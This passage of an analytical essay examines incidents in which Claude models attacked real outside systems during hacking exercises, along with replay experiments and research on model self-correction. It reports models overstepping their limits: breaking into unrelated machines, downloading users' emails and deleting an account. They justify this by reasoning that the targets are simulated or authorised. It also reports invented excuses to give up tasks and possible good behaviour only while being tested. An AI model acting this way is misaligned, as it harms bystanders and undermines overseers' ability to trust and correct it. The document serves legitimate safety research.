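When questioned, the model conceded at least some bias in every answer and conceded it fully in 60%. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion and said the environment was real. The question was leading, though. In Anthropic's example, the user tells the model that it has treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, then asks if that is biased. The 28% is better evidence of self-correction, because the model could have admitted the bias without changing its conclusion.

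Another question asked whether the model would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Its stated rule against attacking real systems rarely stopped it because it could claim that the target wasn't real.

### An eventual stop that rarely recurred

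After deciding the internet was a replica, the model scanned the network addresses around its lost target. It assumed the machines there were other contestants' targets and broke into one, which belonged to an unrelated organisation. More than 450 actions after it began attacking these machines, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

To see how likely this was, Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, with and without changes:

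| Change | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictional | 0% |
| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill saying the setting is real | 100% |
| Prefill saying the setting is simulated | 0% |

The model never stopped when the company looked fictional, so the real name mattered, but seeing it was rarely enough to make the model stop. It stopped reliably only when the researchers wrote the conclusion into its reasoning. That insertion changed its behaviour every time, whereas models in Macar and colleagues' experiments often ignored handwritten insertions. However, prefilling the conclusion skips the step where the model misinterprets the evidence.

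A 5.5% chance of stopping could still add up over a long run. If every ten actions gave the model a new and independent chance, the probability that it would stop within 120 actions would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{12} \approx 0.49$$

or about even. But the chances may not be independent. If the model carries the same belief from one decision to the next, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The prefill results give some support to the second possibility, since the model never stopped once its reasoning said that the setting was simulated.

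### A real company mistaken for a permitted target

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the assigned target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. The incident included four runs of this exercise, and the model mistook the same real company for its target in all of them.

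Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with 433 real users. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its reasons were that the company shared the target's name and that it could reach the company from the exercise network.

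The second reason was wrong because the connection was open by mistake. Being able to reach the company was not evidence of permission, though it would have been on a sealed network. As with Mythos 5, reaching a real website should have made the model doubt the prompt.

The model also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", where CTF stands for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. A model looking for signs of the exercise could take such an account as evidence that the organisers had prepared the site. Opus 4.7 later reasoned that the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the flag. Traces of one attack may therefore have misled the model during another, although Anthropic doesn't establish this.

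When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, the model gave an average of 47% to a real company working with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. By its own estimate, there was a one in four chance that it was attacking a bystander, which should have been enough to make it check before it deleted anything.

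Anthropic then tested whether clues about authorisation would change what the model did:

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Took more aggressive action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| Record showing that the business is years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| User message forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The business record made almost no difference, as expected, since the model already believed that the company was real. The notice cut the share of replays with any action against the company from about 69% to 23%. These percentages would fit groups of 48 replays, in which case the number fell from 33 to 11, which is unlikely to be chance.

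Without such clues, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. In one exchange, it had just put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. The questions added no facts about the company, but they made the model look for a specific grant of permission, which did not exist.

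### An outside machine taken for part of the exercise

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for other ways to finish. It got onto the internet, took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information.

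The model never described its environment as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning blocks, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. One of its reasons was that they had all started at the same time, as they would in a newly set up exercise. It considered that the machines might belong to someone else in only about 1% of the blocks. In one of those, it correctly wrote that they were probably not part of its challenge, but it went on to attack them anyway.

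When questioned, the model said 79% of the time that the machines were built for the exercise and 21% of the time that they were real systems taking part in it. It never said that they most likely belonged to an unrelated third party, and it always said that it was authorised. These results can't be compared with Opus 4.7's average of 25% for an unrelated company to show which model had more doubt. A model that gave an unrelated owner a 25% chance would also choose another explanation every time if it had to name the most likely one.

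Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this incident, because its first review missed the incident. It is less concerned about this model than about the others, partly because the model tried to stop.

### A permitted way to give up

Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a new instruction to test whether a working way to end the task would have changed what the model did. The model could use a command to end the task without penalty if it believed that a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. It had to give a valid justification.

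With this option, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When replays started at the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. So the option worked much better before the model started looking for another way to finish.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real. Another experiment suggests that pressure to finish also contributed to the misreading. When researchers showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real, it never attacked the targets in front of it, but it always began looking for simulated ones instead of giving up. A model that keeps looking until it finds an acceptable target has many chances to mistake a real system for a simulated one.

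The instruction removed the pressure, but it also told the model that the environment might fail, which makes it easier to interpret a dead target as a fault rather than as part of the puzzle. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling some copies of the model only that faults happen and others only that stopping is allowed.

Impossible tasks also contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some of the institute's exercises declared the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network.

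A model that is allowed to give up may do so to avoid difficult work. In Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved a made-up excuse to give up. Requiring a valid justification addresses this, but someone has to check it. The instruction also wouldn't clearly cover Opus 4.7's situation, because its target was still running and the model just hadn't found the flag.

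### Newer models in the same situations

To see whether newer models would behave better, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 the transcripts up to a point just before the harmful actions and let them take the next turn. The table shows roughly how often each model did not go ahead:

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
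| Research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than the original model on all three transcripts. But Anthropic chose these transcripts because the original models had gone ahead, so other models would probably look better even if they were no safer in general. The newer models were also continuing another model's reasoning, which may influence them less than their own. On the research model's transcript, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, more often than Mythos 5.1.

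In the simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. The latter two rates are much lower than Mythos 5's, but higher than those of the models before it, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest rates in the simulation even though it had attacked a real company in four earlier runs.

In a separate set of ordinary programming and data tasks, the model could finish only by getting past the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Such results depend heavily on the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a larger set of more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside its permitted area 21% of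 the time. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

### The search for causes in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning and did not find a single cause. The share of training episodes with mild forms of such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. This counts against the hypothesis that training rewarded the reasoning, which should have made it more common.

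These mild forms don't predict the more serious behaviour well either. Mythos 5.1 showed them in about 2.5% of late episodes, slightly more often than Mythos 5, but it averaged about 1.6 on the scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, far better than Mythos 5's 4.1. Most of the flagged episodes had little to do with simulations. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. It used the excuse that the situation wasn't real in only 0.5%.

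The better models didn't clearly use the simulation excuse less often than the worse ones. Anthropic looked for it in computer tasks from late in training and found it in about 0.14% of Mythos 5's episodes, 0.21% of Opus 5's and 0.022% of Mythos 5.1's. These rates fit the improvement in Mythos 5.1 but not the one in Opus 5, although each model had a different mix of training tasks.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing what the task intended, explains much of the difference in how often models cross boundaries. As evidence, it cites a version of Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained to reward hack. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version attacked in 38% of runs, and the released models never did. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the Mythos 5 incident,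 especially since Mythos 5 never attacked in that simulation.

The comparison with the copy of Mythos 5 that trained on more impossible tasks suggests a possible remedy but doesn't identify the cause. It also relies on simulated scenarios, as do most of the results for newer models.

### Whether a simulation can test the belief

A basic problem with a simulated replication is that a model that says it is in a simulation is right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they said they were in a simulation. In some of those runs they may have had good reason to think so, because another language model wrote the supposedly human messages, which could sound artificial.

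The dangerous mistake is to judge a real system to be simulated, but a replica can only measure how often a model correctly recognizes a simulated one. A model that always tells the two apart and attacks only simulated systems might attack in every run of the replication and never harm anyone. Another model might notice that it is in a test, behave well because researchers are watching, and attack in real use. This second model would appear safer in the replication.

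This problem underlies the disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute, which both published analyses of the institute's incident on 23 October 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. According to XenoSpectrum, both organisations found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while the institute says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

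The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't favour the same one for every model. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severe actions when they did reach that conclusion. That counts somewhat against the institute's explanation, if the models' reasoning can be trusted on this point. Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. It left its permitted area least often, but Anthropic found that it and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude models. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

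An experimenter could vary how suspicious Mythos 5.2 is while keeping the task the same. If the model became more willing to cross boundaries as its suspicion fell, that would support the institute's explanation. If its behaviour stayed the same, training would be the better explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, though this may seem unfair to a model that has correctly recognised a replica. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and found similar results in models from other companies. The Indian Express adds that the institute found no cases in which Mythos 5 wrongly argued that its targets were real. These one-sided errors don't prove that the model was rationalising, because a strong but honest expectation of being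 in a simulation could also produce them. Either way, the safety of a model that attacks whatever it considers simulated depends on how well it can tell simulated targets from real ones, and the research model got this wrong in 75% of replays.

Independent investigators may be able to answer some of these questions. METR, which agreed to investigate the Claude incidents, has called for similar investigations across the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to establish which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has given METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

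Two later METR publications about Anthropic are separate from that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's August risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. A report from 5 November examines how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

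The additional transcripts could be especially useful because the model went on to attack in all of the incidents. Runs in which a model reached something real and left it alone would show how often models get this right and what they noticed when they did.

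## Experiments on whether models can find their own errors

Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown tool results without the history, recognised many signs of a real system that the original had explained away. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had made a similar comparison three years earlier, with much simpler mistakes, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, then used new sessions to ask each model about the false claims it had made in support of wrong answers.

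A third of the questions asked whether a number is prime. Another third asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the rest asked whether a list of flights connects two cities. The correct answer was always yes for the prime-number questions and no for the others, so a model that got one wrong had to invent a factor, a degree or a flight to justify its answer.

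GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. Most of these questions take several steps to work out, and a model that answers in its first word does so before working through them. GPT-4 got 83.4% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60.1%.

When Zhang and colleagues asked whether 9791 is prime, GPT-4 said no and explained that it is 13 × 751. But 13 × 751 is 9763, and 9791 is prime. In a new session, they asked whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and then whether it is divisible by 751, and GPT-4 correctly said no both times. So GPT-4 could tell that the factors were wrong. It had apparently produced them to support the "No" it had already written.

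On average, GPT-4 rejected 87.0% of its false claims in a new session, and ChatGPT rejected 67.4%. These rates depend partly on the questions. Every number in the set was prime, so the right answer to a question about a factor was always "no", and a model that tends to say no would seem good at spotting its errors. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factors, but ChatGPT rejected only 36.9%.

The wrong first word serves as a premise for the rest of the answer, but it isn't a misreading, because the question about 9791 has only one reading. GPT-4 could have found its mistake by multiplying, whereas rechecking the steps wouldn't reveal that a model had picked the wrong Perth. Most experiments on self-correction use errors that rechecking can reveal, so their results may overstate how well models can find misread premises.

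### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it without any new information. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and then answered again. Earlier papers had reported large gains from such reviews, but some of them had used the answer key to end the process as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without the key:

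| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

If models review only the answers that an answer key marks wrong, they can't spoil a right answer, and even random guesses would raise the score. Without the key, accuracy fell. On the maths questions, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

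GPT-4's losses were small. Huang and colleagues gave it 200 questions from each set, so the fall from 95.5% to 91.5% amounts to eight questions. The wording of the review prompt also mattered. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its maths score went from 91.5% to 91.0% after one review and stayed there after a second. The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that reviewing didn't help the stronger models, but less clearly that it harmed them.

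The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces self-correction in general tasks. It found that self-correction works when models receive reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also make it possible. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which behave differently and write long reasoning in which they often abandon or revise earlier steps.

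### The same error in the user's text and the model's

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or, as a prefill, at the beginning of the model's own answer. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model explains that the answer is 2 when the 3 comes from the user, but ends its answer after the 3 when the error is its own prefill.

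Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's text}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's text}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 downloadable models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

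Authorship may not be the whole cause. A model starts a new turn after the user's message but continues its own text from the middle, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of this difference from that of authorship.

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it. With thinking on, it was right in 89.4% of cases. Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

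Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several widely used fine-tuning sets, the median response contains no word like "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The tests were mainly mathematical but almost none of the traces were, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

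The main change since Huang and colleagues' experiment is that training can teach a model to question what it has just written. But planted errors are unusually easy to recognise. When Tsui moved models' own mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did far better with their own false claims in 2023, probably because Zhang and colleagues extracted each claim and asked about it directly.

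*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. That may only be because the stronger models had already avoided the easy errors.

### Naming the error

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in a memory block. They then counted how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B on 30 arithmetic problems:

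| What followed the planted claim | Model named the error |
|---|---|
| Instruction to audit its reasoning | 16.7% |
| Warning that earlier thoughts may contain errors | 3.3% |
| Warning that the arithmetic may be wrong | 0% |
| Instruction to restate each result and verify it | 23.3% |
| Claim repeated in brackets, then audit | 33.3% |
| Claim repeated by the user, then audit | 43.3% |
| Claim repeated by the calculator, then audit | 43.3% |
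| Claim repeated in the memory block, then audit | 70.0% |

Across nine models and three kinds of task, 10 of the 12 model-task combinations showed a significant increase for at least one outside source. The largest increase in each of the ten was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Part of the increase could arise because repeating a claim shows the model where to look. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 6.7 points, so the source mattered as well.

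Chen and colleagues call the failure an illusion because the model often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Changing the source made no significant difference to final answers, but with 30 problems, the test could easily miss a difference of a few answers. Tsui did find large differences in final answers, perhaps because Chen and colleagues always told the model to audit its reasoning and Tsui didn't.

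A model's caution about outside claims also depends on its instructions. In another test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a false claim from the memory block 3.3% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. An agent that is given a mistaken summary of its earlier work and told not to check it could therefore do worse than an agent with no summary.

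Most of the models in these experiments don't produce long reasoning. In a small check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified the planted error in all 57 trials, wherever it appeared, but an arithmetic slip is an easy test for such a model. The reasoning models in the screen puzzles also questioned their wrong beliefs in most failed attempts, but seldom gave them up.

### What a new turn needs to contain

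Bronder studied naturally occurring errors. Qwen3-32B withdrew its 33 unsupported claims only when a lookup result undermined them. The useful and useless results had the same length and format and differed by a single character, so an extra turn without evidence was not enough to make the model withdraw a claim.

A claim counted as unsupported if some possible value of the missing entry would change the correct answer, even if the claim was true. In one case, the model noted in its reasoning that the missing entry could make a second person qualify. It then argued that it couldn't confirm this and named only the other person, even though the prompt had said that a missing entry means unknown, not false.

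Chance played a large part in whether a run produced an unsupported claim. The 33 claims came from 31 prompts, each of which Bronder ran twice, and 29 of those prompts produced an unsupported claim in only one of the two runs. Google's Gemma 4 looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its runs, so it had no unsupported claims to repair. Bronder had to change the prompt format and other parts of the setup for Gemma, so the difference may not come from the model alone.

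All of the repairs changed a definite answer to "not established". Bronder didn't test whether the same kind of evidence would lead a model to give an answer it had wrongly withheld. When someone clarifies which Perth they mean, the model needs to drop its first answer and also work out a new one.

### Reasoning that would have recovered

Some reasoning models seem to recover from mistakes without help if they have time. The evidence comes from attempts to save computation by cutting reasoning short. Software interrupts the model at intervals, makes it give a trial answer, and ends the reasoning if the model seems confident enough or if successive trial answers agree. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software can stop a model that is still exploring or correcting itself. Stopping a 7-billion-parameter model when its trial answers agreed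 saved 81.9% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 58.0% to 35.1%, averaged over five sets of problems. At least a third of the wrong answers (22.9 of 64.9 points) were therefore to problems that the model got right when it could finish.

The model didn't necessarily correct itself on those problems, though, because it may not have settled on its wrong trial answers. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes a geometry problem whose answer is −24/25. For nearly half of its reasoning, the model gave the same wrong value whenever the software made it answer, but it hadn't done any real work on the problem yet. It therefore wasn't correcting an error when it later reached the right answer. On another problem, the model settled on 154 and gave that wrong answer in each of its last 62 trials, so more time made no difference.

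Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that most early-stopping methods failed mainly by stopping too soon, but in some cases the model reached a correct answer, moved on, and never returned to it.

Min and colleagues also found that 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. Their method waits until a reasoning step largely repeats the previous one, then checks whether the trial answer is confident and stable. It saved 26.2% of the tokens on average without lowering accuracy. It might do badly on a misread picture, though, because a model that looks again and repeats its first misreading would also produce repetitive steps and a stable answer.

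### Knowing, doubting and acting

A model can repair an error on its own only if it has enough knowledge to reject the claim, doubts the claim without being prompted, and changes its answer or action because of the doubt. A model may meet some of these conditions but not others. GPT-4 could recognize that 13 is not a factor of 9791 but didn't question its own explanation. Qwen3-32B recognized that a missing entry mattered but answered anyway. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it might be on the real internet but continued its attack.

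If repair requires all three, its probability is

$$P(\text{repair}) = P(\text{know}) \times P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{know}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{know and doubt})$$

Suppose a model has the knowledge to correct 90% of its errors, questions the claim in 20% of those cases, and corrects half of the errors it questions. It then corrects 9% of all its errors. Having the knowledge in every case would raise this only to 10%, but questioning claims twice as often would raise it to 18%.

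The experiments test different parts of a model's ability to find its own errors. Asking about one claim in a new session tests the model's knowledge, because the researcher has already chosen which claim to doubt. Adding "Wait" at the point of the error also prompts the model to doubt the right step, so it tests whether the model can then identify and correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if something else has already located the error.

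A misread premise is harder for a model to correct than a wrong number. The model has to be able to think of the other reading, and it has to doubt a premise that no later step contradicts. If it has built a whole program or plan on that premise, acting on the doubt also means discarding far more work.

### What reconsidering costs

A general request to reconsider takes little effort to write, but Huang and colleagues' single review used three model calls instead of one and usually lowered accuracy. Whether a review pays depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If it is right with probability $a$, and a review fixes a share $f$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, accuracy changes by

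$$(1-a)f - as$$

If a review fixes 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for a model that is right 90% of the time but raises it by 12.5 points for one that is right half the time. Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the large gains from "Wait" don't account for right answers it might spoil.

Having the model reason before answering worked better in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9%, though its answers were longer. Of the 58 remaining errors, 55 still involved a false claim that GPT-4 could reject in a new session.

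A fresh instance of the model doesn't see the old answer, but checking each claim requires another call, and somebody has to pick out the claims. The fresh instance also lacks any true and useful information from the history. The rollback that helped in the dialogue experiments avoids some of this loss because the model keeps the user's clarification.

Several fresh instances of a model can also vote on an answer. In Huang and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5, one answer per problem gave 76.7% accuracy, a vote among three gave 82.5% and a vote among nine gave 88.2%. Letting copies of the model debate, also with nine responses in all, gave 83.0%. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, so it wouldn't have helped with the Chinese phrase about a cat and its owner, which one tuned model read the same way in all 50 translations.

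Bronder tested an outside check that ran only when needed. A program tried each possible value of the missing entry, and if the right answer depended on the value, the program looked it up and gave the model another turn. It did this in 21 of the 64 cases with a missing entry. The model corrected all ten of its wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been lucky guesses, which raised its score from 54 to 64. Each corrected answer took about two lookups and two extra responses. Bronder didn't measure how often the program would run unnecessarily in ordinary use.

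The program could do this because the table marked the missing entry and the rules listed its possible values. A question about daylight in Perth has no blank field labelled "country", so something has to detect that the country is missing before any program can look it up.
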